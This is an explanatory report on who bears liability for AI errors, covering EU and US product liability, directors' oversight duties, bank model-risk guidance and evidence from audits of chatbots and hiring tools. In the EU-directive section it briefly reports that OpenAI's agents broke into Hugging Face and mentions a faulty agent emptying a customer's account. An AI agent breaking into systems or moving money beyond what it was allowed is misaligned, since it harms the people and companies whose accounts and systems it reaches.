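The directive also would not cover the loss from Air Canada's wrong answer about bereavement fares, or a much larger loss, such as the money missing after a faulty AI agent emptied someone's account. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear any losses.

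US product liability law has a similar limit, which courts call the economic loss rule. Without it, liability for a single wrong answer that affects thousands of people's finances could ruin a company. But the people who lose money still have to rely on contract, consumer protection or negligence law. Product liability therefore gives companies a strong reason to test for answers that could injure someone, but almost no reason to test for wrong answers about refunds.

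### Late national laws and an abandoned directive

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 had finished, twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known progress. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and eastern Europe, later also listed Slovakia as finished. In late November, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had still not adopted their laws.

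Germany met the deadline. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) reports that the Bundestag scheduled its vote on the new product liability law for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that the law had passed. It covers apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

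These delays matter to injured people because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If their country is late, they may have to rely on the old national law until parliament acts, though Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively. The new laws may also differ between countries. Finland and Sweden propose wording that could make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

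The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have kept liability dependent on fault but made negligence claims easier by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's output. Unlike the product liability rules, it could have helped people with purely financial losses where national law allowed such claims.

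In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home and wanted a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had also called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

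The new directive already covers AI that injures people at home, which weakens the charger comparison. Critics have a better case on financial losses and harm to companies. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in summer 2026. As a company, Hugging Face could not claim under the new directive. The AI Act imposes duties and fines but doesn't give victims a right to damages either. Whether to revive the abandoned directive therefore depends on who should bear these losses.

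### Medical devices as a working model

AI medical devices come closest to having a complete system of checks, because US regulators can examine them before and after sale. Most reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance often doesn't require a clinical trial. The highest-risk devices need full approval, which requires stronger evidence that they are safe and effective.

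Since 2022 a company has been able to get some future changes approved in advance. Its change control plan describes each intended change, the method for making and testing it, and the risks. Suppose a company sells software that detects tumours on scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner if the new version finds at least 95 percent of tumours in a fresh set of 1,000 positive scans, with no more false alarms than before. If it meets both conditions, the company can release it without a new application.

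Once a device is on sale, the company must usually report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm. The agency can also order further studies of some devices. Since February 2026, the agency's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device manufacturers, which covers how they handle complaints and corrections.

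*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) suggests that clearance misses some problems. It linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43 percent of which came within a year of authorisation. Many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, though this doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls. A recall can also be a sign that monitoring works, because a device that nobody checks will have no recalls. Dolin and colleagues note that few such tools have a surveillance plan, so the true number of faults is probably higher.

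Some clinical software does not go through FDA review. A 2016 law exempts certain tools if clinicians can check the basis for the tools' recommendations. The first version of Epic's sepsis model reached hospitals without FDA clearance.

The FDA's more thorough checks give device manufacturers more protection from lawsuits. Full approval blocks many lawsuits under state law, but 510(k) clearance generally does not. Similarly, an AI developer that passes a brief audit of its documents shouldn't get the same legal protection as one that has proved its system safe in use.

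### Where AI differs from other products

An inspector who measures a faulty ladder will find the same fault every time, but an AI assistant may give a dangerous answer only occasionally. If it gives dangerous advice about electricity once in 5,000 tries, an expert who repeats the question 1,000 times has an 82 percent chance of never seeing that answer. The customer may therefore need the original log to prove what happened. If a court treated each bad answer as a manufacturing defect, like an exploding bottle, the company would be liable however rare such answers were. If the court judged the assistant's design instead, it would have to decide what rate of bad answers is acceptable. The company should compare the assistant's rate with realistic alternatives, such as how often its phone staff give dangerous advice.

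**Open-ended uses.** A ladder has a few foreseeable uses, but customers can ask an assistant anything. The developer of a general model can't test every use in advance, but it can test for common dangers and publish the results. An insurer that deploys the model can then test the questions its own customers are likely to ask. A home insurer can foresee questions about electricity, even if its assistant's stated purpose is to explain policies, and shouldn't be able to avoid testing them by calling them misuse.

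Traditional product law focuses on a product's condition when it leaves the factory. But updates can change an AI system after sale, and drift can make it less reliable even without them. The EU directive covers much of this by holding manufacturers responsible for as long as they control the software. US design-defect cases usually concern the product as sold, so a claimant may need to treat each update as a new version with its own design.

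A factory fault may affect only one batch, but a bad update can reach every customer on the same day. Suppose an update makes the assistant give dangerous advice in one of every 200 answers. In a week, the insurer's customers would receive about 233 of these answers. If the insurer first gave the update to 5 percent of customers, those customers would receive about 12. Staff who graded 400 of that group's answers would have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one dangerous answer. Releasing updates gradually should be a standard duty for systems that can injure people.

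Under the EU directive, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts treat all copies of a software version as one series, one successful claim could help everyone injured by that version.

Recalling a car is expensive, and many owners never bring it in. The developer can correct an online assistant cheaply and for everyone at once, so the main reason for not imposing a general duty to recall is weaker here. But the correction doesn't help customers who have already acted on a wrong answer, so the insurer still has to contact them.

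US courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of an earlier defect, and under EU law an update does not by itself show that the previous version was defective. Neither rule prevents a claimant from using earlier complaints to show that the company knew about the danger.

### Which duties should change

| Manufacturer's duty | How it should apply to AI |
| --- | --- |
| Design a safe product | Largely unchanged. The developer compares the whole system with feasible alternatives |
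| Test before sale | Test for error rates in each important use, and again after any significant change |
| Warn users | Put specific warnings next to dangerous answers, since a general disclaimer does little |
| Watch for defects | Grade random samples from the log as well as investigating complaints |
| Report dangers | Report the fault and the number of people affected, without a separate report for every bad answer |
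| Recall defective products | Switch off or repair the system, then contact people who received harmful answers |

These changes suit a system that its developer runs online. If people can download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer can't switch off their copies or see how they use them. It can publish a correction and a warning, but it is then much closer to a car manufacturer waiting for owners to respond to a recall. It has more reason to test thoroughly before release, because it may have no reliable way to repair the model afterwards.

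## What must directors and managers do?

Directors must make an honest effort to learn about their company's most serious risks, which can include AI errors, and must respond to clear warnings. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, courts rarely hold directors liable for doing this badly. Managers have the more detailed job of deciding who tests each system, who hears about failures and who can stop a release. US bank regulators have described how to do this since 2011, but their new guidance from April 2026 excludes generative AI, which includes the language models behind most chatbots.

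### The duty of oversight

When a company has to pay for its AI's errors, shareholders may try to recover the money from its directors. They usually bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the customers it harmed. Because the board normally decides whether the company sues, shareholders must first ask it to bring the claim. They can skip this step only if too many directors could not decide impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves.

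The leading case, from 1996, involved Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Chancellor William Allen of Delaware's Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting violations to them. But he called a claim that directors had failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on (Ervine, 2026, *Duty of Oversight*).

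In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that directors can be liable if they never set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Matera, 2026) explains that both grounds require bad faith. The bank in *Stone* had paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. Its shareholders lost because the directors had set up a reasonable system, even though it failed.

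*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell killed three people. The company had no board committee for food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. According to Mayer Brown (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the facts suggested that directors had consciously made no effort to set up a reporting system. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was essential to its survival. Courts now call such risks "mission-critical" and expect boards to supervise them more closely.

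The Blue Bell case went to trial in March 2026, more than a decade after the outbreak. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had troubled the court.

The first Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) allowed claims against the directors to proceed. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss the subject regularly. Under the settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million and created a board committee on aerospace safety.

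### Officers and the Teligent ruling

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, a company's senior managers, also have a duty of oversight within their own areas. Matera notes in *Algorithmic Oversight* that this extension is still debated.

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the Caremark standard for board oversight in September 2025 to Teligent, a bankrupt drug manufacturer. *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (Bonadurer, 2026) reports that the company allegedly had no board committee for compliance with FDA rules and no requirement that managers tell the board about problems. Managers sometimes told the board anyway, but the court held that a system is inadequate if managers decide whether and when to report. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery allows another Caremark claim to proceed* quotes the court's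 description of the allegations as "about as close to an utter failure" as it gets.

The court allowed the claims against the chief executive and chief scientific officer to proceed because FDA compliance was part of their jobs. It dismissed the claims against the chief financial officer, whose job did not include it. If a company puts one officer in charge of AI testing, that officer is therefore the most likely to face such a claim.

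The claim that Teligent's directors had ignored warnings failed. FDA warning letters had reached them, but the reporting was so poor that they did not seem to understand how serious the letters were. Teligent's administrator could also sue more easily than most claimants, because the bankrupt company was suing in its own name and nobody had to show that its board was unable to decide impartially.

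### Why the second Boeing suit failed

In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026) dismissed their claims on 13 August 2026 in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

By then Boeing's board discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders filled 95 pages with extracts from the reports these directors had received and argued that nearly every one was a "red flag". The court disagreed for several reasons.

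- Many of the reports concerned business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, and not violations of law.
- Some did not tell the board enough. The directors knew that the aviation regulator had sent letters of investigation, but nothing showed that they knew the letters were about missing records of removed parts.
- Others had no connection with the accident, such as reports of debris left inside aircraft.

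The most instructive reports concerned workers who wrongly certified production steps as complete. Managers told the board that the problem had persisted from 2021 to 2023 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. The court still found no bad faith, because managers were investigating the causes and training staff. Directors can therefore know that efforts to fix a problem have been failing for years without breaching this duty, provided they believe the company is really trying.

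Yim, Cohen and colleagues read the ruling as narrowing the law in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. But weeks after Teligent, the court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of Regions Bank who had allegedly ignored warnings about overdraft fees. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes another successful pleading, about a board that allegedly failed to respond to clear signs of sexual misconduct.

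### When are AI errors mission-critical?

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported in June that there was still no final decision, and no later ruling appears to have changed this. In the closest case, a shareholder alleged that a telecommunications company had failed to stop its parent from centralising customer data to train AI. The court dismissed the claim in 2024 because the shareholder should have asked the board to sue first, according to Law360's *Delaware vice chancellor shareholder does not show presuit demand was futile* (2024).

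Shareholders have since sued directors over AI elsewhere. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) describes an April 2026 suit in a California federal court alleging that Adobe's directors knowingly let the company train AI on pirated books. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports a similar suit against the board of Google's parent company in November. Both suits mainly concern training data, but according to The D&O Diary, lawsuits over discrimination or other harm by AI could lead to similar claims against directors.

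*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, notes that Delaware courts have given no clear test for which risks are mission-critical. It suggests that AI risks might support a claim where AI is the company's main business, is central to its operations or supports a high-risk activity, and even where routine use causes foreseeable harm. The last category seems too broad after the second Boeing ruling, which requires signs of illegality or impending serious damage to the company. The table applies the cases to AI errors, though a court could apply them differently.

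| Company | AI error | Mission-critical? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer that sells only hiring software | The software discriminates unlawfully | Very likely |
| Manufacturer of AI medical devices | The software misses tumours, and the company does not report it to the FDA | Very likely |
| Home insurer whose assistant handles most claims questions | The assistant often misstates cover, which the law forbids | Probably |
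| The same insurer | The assistant gives the wrong closing time for the phone line | No |
| Airline | A chatbot occasionally gives wrong advice about refunds | Probably not |

A court might also distinguish between an AI system that breaks the law and one that criminals attack. After hackers compromised SolarWinds, a software company, the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against its directors. The court treated crimes by outsiders as mainly a business risk when no law requires particular safeguards. Directors have much less discretion when the company's own product breaks the law.

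### A poor audit and an ignored one

Suppose the insurer's directors order quarterly tests of its assistant, but the tests don't cover water damage. The assistant gives thousands of wrong answers about it, and the insurer has to compensate its customers. An oversight claim against the directors would almost certainly fail because, although they were careless, they tried to supervise the system. Even gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness, is not bad faith. Most large Delaware companies also exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness.

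The outcome could be different if the tests had revealed the errors, the legal department had told the board that the errors broke the law, and the board had left the assistant running without acting on the warning. The directors would then have known about a violation and chosen to let it continue.

| What the directors did about unlawful answers | Likely breach of the duty of oversight? | Closest case |
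| --- | --- | --- |
| Never arranged for anyone to tell them about AI errors | Possibly, if the risk is mission-critical | Teligent |
| Set up audits that missed the errors | No | *Stone v. Ritter* |
| Learned of the errors and ordered repairs that did not work | Usually not | Boeing, 2026 |
| Received a clear warning and consciously ignored it | Possibly | Regions Bank |
| Kept the answers because they reduced claims payments | Very likely | Massey Energy |

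Massey was a coal company whose chief executive allegedly flouted safety laws to cut costs. Zurn describes the facts of the Massey case as extreme and treats knowingly breaking the law for profit as the most serious kind of oversight failure.

Avoiding reports so as not to be accused of ignoring warnings is a poor strategy for directors. In Teligent, the lack of reports became the main evidence against the board. In the second Boeing ruling, the court refused to treat extensive reporting as evidence of disloyalty, which should reassure directors who ask for detailed information. The law thus gives boards a good reason to commission audits and respond to them, but very little reason to check their quality.

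UK law is stricter than Delaware law. The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, so a director can breach the duty through carelessness alone, and the company cannot exempt directors from it in advance. After a trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, a court disqualified three former executives from acting as directors. It held that directors may delegate work but must still supervise it. A UK board that never asked whether the insurer's tests covered water damage would be at greater legal risk than a Delaware board. But shareholders need the court's permission to continue a derivative claim, so UK directors seldom face one.

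### What should the board see?

According to Matera, good oversight typically requires a manager who is clearly responsible for the system, regular reports, periodic reviews of the system's performance and limits, and a reliable way to pass on serious problems. The insurer's board does not need to read transcripts or understand how the model works. Directors may rely on experts but should reconsider from time to time whether that reliance is reasonable.

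The insurer samples 400 random answers a week, or 5,200 a quarter, and samples the riskiest subjects separately. A useful quarterly report could fit on one page.

| Item | Result this quarter | What the board should ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall error rate | 83 errors in 5,200 answers, so 1.6 percent and probably below 1.9 percent | Has the sample or the grading changed? |
| Cover for flooded basements | 18 unlawful misstatements in 120 answers | Has the insurer stopped these answers and contacted customers? |
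| Disclosure of another customer's data | One case, reported to the board within 24 hours | What caused it? |
| Overdue repairs | Two, including one from last quarter | Who is responsible, and what is the new date? |
| Updates released before testing | One | Who approved it? |
| Not tested | Questions with photographs | When will testers cover them? |

The overall error rate is within the insurer's 2 percent limit, but if the assistant gave 1,500 answers about basements in the quarter, about 225 were unlawful. A board that saw only the overall rate could honestly believe the assistant was working well.

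Some companies also use AI to sort complaints or look for violations, so an error can stop a warning from reaching the board. Directors cannot consciously ignore an alert that the software never raised. But Matera argues that signs of a faulty monitoring system can themselves be red flags. If complaints to the regulator double while the insurer's software reports the same number of problems every month, the board should ask whether the software still works.

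The minutes should record what directors asked and what managers agreed to do. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to keep these records as discussions happen, assign responsibility for mission-critical risks, and maintain ways to report and repair problems. Shareholders can often obtain board papers before they sue, and Ervine notes that evidence of a careful process may persuade their lawyers not to bring a case. This protects the directors, but customers benefit only if someone carries out the agreed repairs.

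### What banks already do

Banks use statistical models to approve loans and predict losses, and a bad model can cost them a lot of money. In 2011 US regulators published guidance on this risk, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it but kept the main practices. These practices are the closest established template for an internal audit programme, and the insurer could adopt them although it is not a bank.

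The first is independent validation, in which experts check a model's design, assumptions and data, normally before its first use. They need to be independent enough to be objective. At the insurer, they should not report to the team that built the assistant or receive a bonus when it launches.

The guidance also calls for outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. If the insurer's AI system estimates that 500 repairs will cost $6,000 on average and the bills average $6,900, its estimates are too low and the insurer may be setting aside too little money. A chatbot's answers about cover have no later outcome to compare them with, so graders have to judge them.

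After release, validation continues as monitoring for drift. Validation and monitoring also apply to purchased models, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret.

The fourth practice is "effective challenge", which requires the people who question a model to have expertise, independence and enough standing in the company to get it changed. An analyst who finds 40 errors can't effectively challenge a release if the head of sales can overrule the analyst.

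Banks also commonly keep an inventory of their models. An AI inventory should include tools that employees use for their own work. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) gives the example of a company whose staff used AI to draft its chief executive's answers to investors. Nobody checked the drafts thoroughly, and one misdescribed the company's compliance with disclosure rules. An inventory can also reveal shared weaknesses. If the insurer's assistant and its claims software use the same language model, one faulty update could damage both.

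### What SR 26-2 changed

The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
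| Banks it mainly concerns | Banks in general, with simpler practices for simpler ones | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| If a bank does not follow it | Examiners could criticise the bank | No criticism for that alone, though regulators can act on unsafe practices or violations of law |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving" |

Agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as moving money between accounts. The exclusion leads to odd results. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to score loan applications and a language model to write letters explaining refusals to applicants. SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the language model, although US law requires the bank to give the true reasons for a refusal. If the bank let an AI agent make the whole decision, the agent would also fall outside the guidance, even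 though it could do more harm.

Commentators disagree about what the exclusion means. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the risks of AI agents on their own. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that regulators left these systems out because they change too fast for a fixed framework. The second reading fits the text better, since regulators tell banks in a footnote to use their existing risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out. But internal auditors at banks have lost a published criterion for judging those controls, and each bank now has to write its own.

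The regulators said in April that they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned on 9 July. A request for information only gathers views, so new guidance could be a long way off. Until then, banks can sensibly apply the old practices to chatbots and agents, using graders where they can't check outputs against later outcomes.

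### Do companies test their AI policies?

*AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) reports that most organisations that use AI have a policy for it, but far fewer test whether the policy works. Internal auditors are often the ones who find errors, after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap*, written by lawyers, also says that most companies lack governance to match their use of AI. Law firms sell advice on this subject, so their impression is weaker evidence than a survey that counts actual tests, and precise figures are scarce.

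Testing a policy can be simple. If the policy requires staff to check every reference an AI system supplies, an internal auditor can look up 50 randomly chosen references from recent reports. If all 50 exist, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 6 percent of such references are invented. If three do not exist, the policy is failing, even if the training records are in order.

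### How a finding should reach the board

A tester who discovers the insurer's 18 unlawful answers about basements should report them to the product owner, who is responsible for the assistant, and to the risk function at the same time. The product owner may be under pressure to keep the assistant running, so the risk function should not have to rely on that person to pass on the finding.

| Who | What they do | What they can stop |
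| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester | Records the error, its severity and the evidence | Any release that fails a limit set in advance |
| Product owner | Contains the error and repairs the system | The live system or any part of it |
| Risk function, with legal advice | Decides whether the error breaks the law and checks the repair | Any release, and any restart after a serious error |
| Internal audit | Checks whether everyone else did their job, and reports to the board's audit committee | Nothing routinely, but it can take a concern straight to the board |
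| Board or its committee | Reviews serious findings, overdue repairs and overruled objections | Anything, by ordering management to act |

On the first day, the product owner sends all questions about basements to staff. The risk function confirms that the answers were unlawful and tells the board's committee within 24 hours. Boeing set the same target for telling its directors about significant safety incidents. After the developer repairs the assistant, testers who did not work on the repair check it, and the insurer contacts the customers the assistant misled.

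If the repair is late and the head of sales wants to release an update anyway, the risk function should be able to refuse. If the chief executive can overrule that refusal, they should give the board written reasons before the release. This gives the risk function real authority and makes the chief executive answerable for the result. One person should be able to stop a system, but restarting it after a serious error should require two, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than more unlawful answers.

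Internal auditors should not approve releases, since they later judge whether the approvals were sound. SR 26-2 says internal audit should assess whether the bank manages its model risk rigorously and effectively, and generally should not repeat the validators' work. At the insurer, this assessment would include asking why the original test missed the basement problem.

Auditors can also test the reporting route. Boeing hid objects in aircraft to see whether inspectors would find them. The insurer's auditors could slip ten known wrong answers into the weekly sample and track how many are caught and reported. If graders catch nine but only four reach the risk function, the graders are doing well, but the insurer needs to fix how it passes on their findings.

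## Do audits reduce errors?

Audits are good at finding errors in AI systems, and there is some evidence that companies fix errors after an auditor publishes them. There is almost no evidence on whether users then encounter fewer errors. An auditor may find that an insurer's assistant misstates cover for flooded basements because it relies on an outdated booklet, but customers don't benefit if the insurer keeps using that booklet.

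### Do audits find errors?

There is strong evidence that audits find errors. Outside auditors have repeatedly found high error rates in products that companies had already released, including Epic's sepsis model. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded over 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The study covered 18 countries and 14 languages and followed an earlier one by the BBC. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published the results that October as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

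| Problem | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| A significant problem of any kind | 45 percent |
| A serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or misleading attribution | 31 percent |
| A major accuracy problem, such as invented or outdated details | 20 percent |

The 45 percent figure is therefore not the share of answers that were false. Gemini also raised it considerably, since EBU (2025) found significant problems in 76 percent of Gemini's answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent. The graders worked for news organisations, which compete with chatbots for audiences and may be stricter about attribution than most readers. Having outsiders grade some of the same answers would show how much this affected the results.

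Several groups have tested what chatbots tell voters. AI Democracy Projects (2024) had more than 40 experts grade five models' answers to 26 questions. In May 2026 the company Forum AI asked four chatbots over 3,100 questions about the news, including elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nix (2026) reported on a third test in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) covered a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

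| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Democracy Projects, 2024 | Inaccurate | More than half |
| Forum AI, May 2026, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36 percent |
| Forum AI, the same answers | Poor accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90 percent |
| Test reported by Nix, September 2026 | Incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |
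| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Wrong or outdated, on voting logistics | 14 percent |

The tests used different questions, models and criteria, so the falling numbers don't prove that chatbots improved. Forum AI's two figures differ only because they use different criteria. States United's *AI and Elections* did find that chatbots' accuracy was improving in 2026, although their answers to voters were often incomplete.

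In the test NPR reported, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers a third of the time, Copilot a quarter and ChatGPT a tenth. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers. The objection is reasonable, since voters use the full product, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website, which largely answers it. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

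Small samples can prove that a chatbot makes errors but are less useful for ranking products. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) collected 400 answers about voting in ten US states from each of six chatbots. If two chatbots each fail on about 30 percent of 400 answers, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 6 percentage points.

In an older audit, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, put over 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools gave false information, or cited sources that didn't support their claims, in 17 to 33 percent of answers. Some of the marketing had promised hallucination-free citations.

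In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI reported that ChatGPT and three newer legal research tools scored 74 to 78 percent on a similar number of questions, compared with 69 percent for lawyers. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so those results can't show whether the tools in the Stanford audit had improved.

### Do companies fix the errors?

The evidence that audits reduce errors is moderate at best. In the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, 51 percent of chatbots' answers to its questions had significant problems. ASIS International reports that the figure in the later study was 37 percent. The companies may have responded to the first study, but their models were also improving for other reasons. Nobody can separate the two effects without comparing these chatbots to a similar one that the BBC left out of its first study.

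Auditors sometimes report a more direct effect. In *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, AlgorithmWatch says its research substantially improved Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. This is the group's own assessment, though it had studied Copilot in several rounds and could see it change.

The best-known study of whether companies respond to an audit is *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. It followed up an earlier audit, in which Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested whether facial-analysis software correctly identified people's sex in 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from six countries. They published the results in February 2018, naming Face++, IBM and Microsoft, and all three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini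 tested these versions on the same pictures, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | The same, August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 percent | 4.1 percent |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 percent | 1.5 percent |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 percent | 17.0 percent |
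| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 percent |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 percent |

In August 2018, the two new companies had error rates similar to those the first three had before the audit. This and the timing of the new versions suggest that the first three would not have improved so much if nobody had named them.

But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier. If Amazon's error rate had fallen from, say, 60 percent to 31 percent over the same period, industry-wide progress could explain much of the first three companies' improvement. The auditors also didn't choose those three at random, and five companies are too few to rule out other differences between them. IBM's new error rate was closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's.

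Using the same pictures twice makes the two audits comparable, but a company could improve on those pictures, or on similar official portraits, without doing as well on blurry photographs from a security camera. A second, secret set of pictures would have tested this. The study also didn't measure how many people the software misclassified in everyday use, or what happened to them. It is good evidence that publicity can prompt companies to fix a specific, measurable fault, but much weaker evidence about audits that companies keep private.

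### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City has required audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, under Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the employer's three main duties:

- An independent auditor must check the tool every year and calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website.
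- It must tell candidates that it uses the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Candidates can ask for another process, but the employer generally doesn't have to offer one. The law doesn't cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies with this law if it publishes that figure, although it could still face a discrimination claim.

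In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as job applicants might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, 14 (about 5 percent) had published an audit.

The data don't show that 95 percent of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. Suppose two employers use the same software to score applicants. One bases half its decision on the score and a quarter each on an interview and a written test, so the law applies. The other gives the score 30 percent and the interview 40 percent, so it doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether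 the law applies, and applicants can't see the weights.

The compliance rate is the number of employers that published an audit divided by the number the law covers. If the law covered only 14 of the 267 employers, the rate could be 100 percent. If it covered 140, the rate would be at most 10 percent. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" to mean that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer might also have emailed its notices, or hidden its audit so well that the students missed it.

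A regulator could settle the matter by picking 200 employers at random and inspecting how each one makes its hiring decisions.

### What the published audits contain

Employers also have a reason to publish only favourable results. In the audits the students found, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.80. Yet auditors told researchers that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with low ratios before the students began their search. This is what one would expect to see if employers suppressed bad results, but it does not prove that they do.

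*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives less favourable results for a larger set of 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. This doesn't contradict the earlier count of individual ratios, because a single low ratio is enough to include an audit in the 53 percent.

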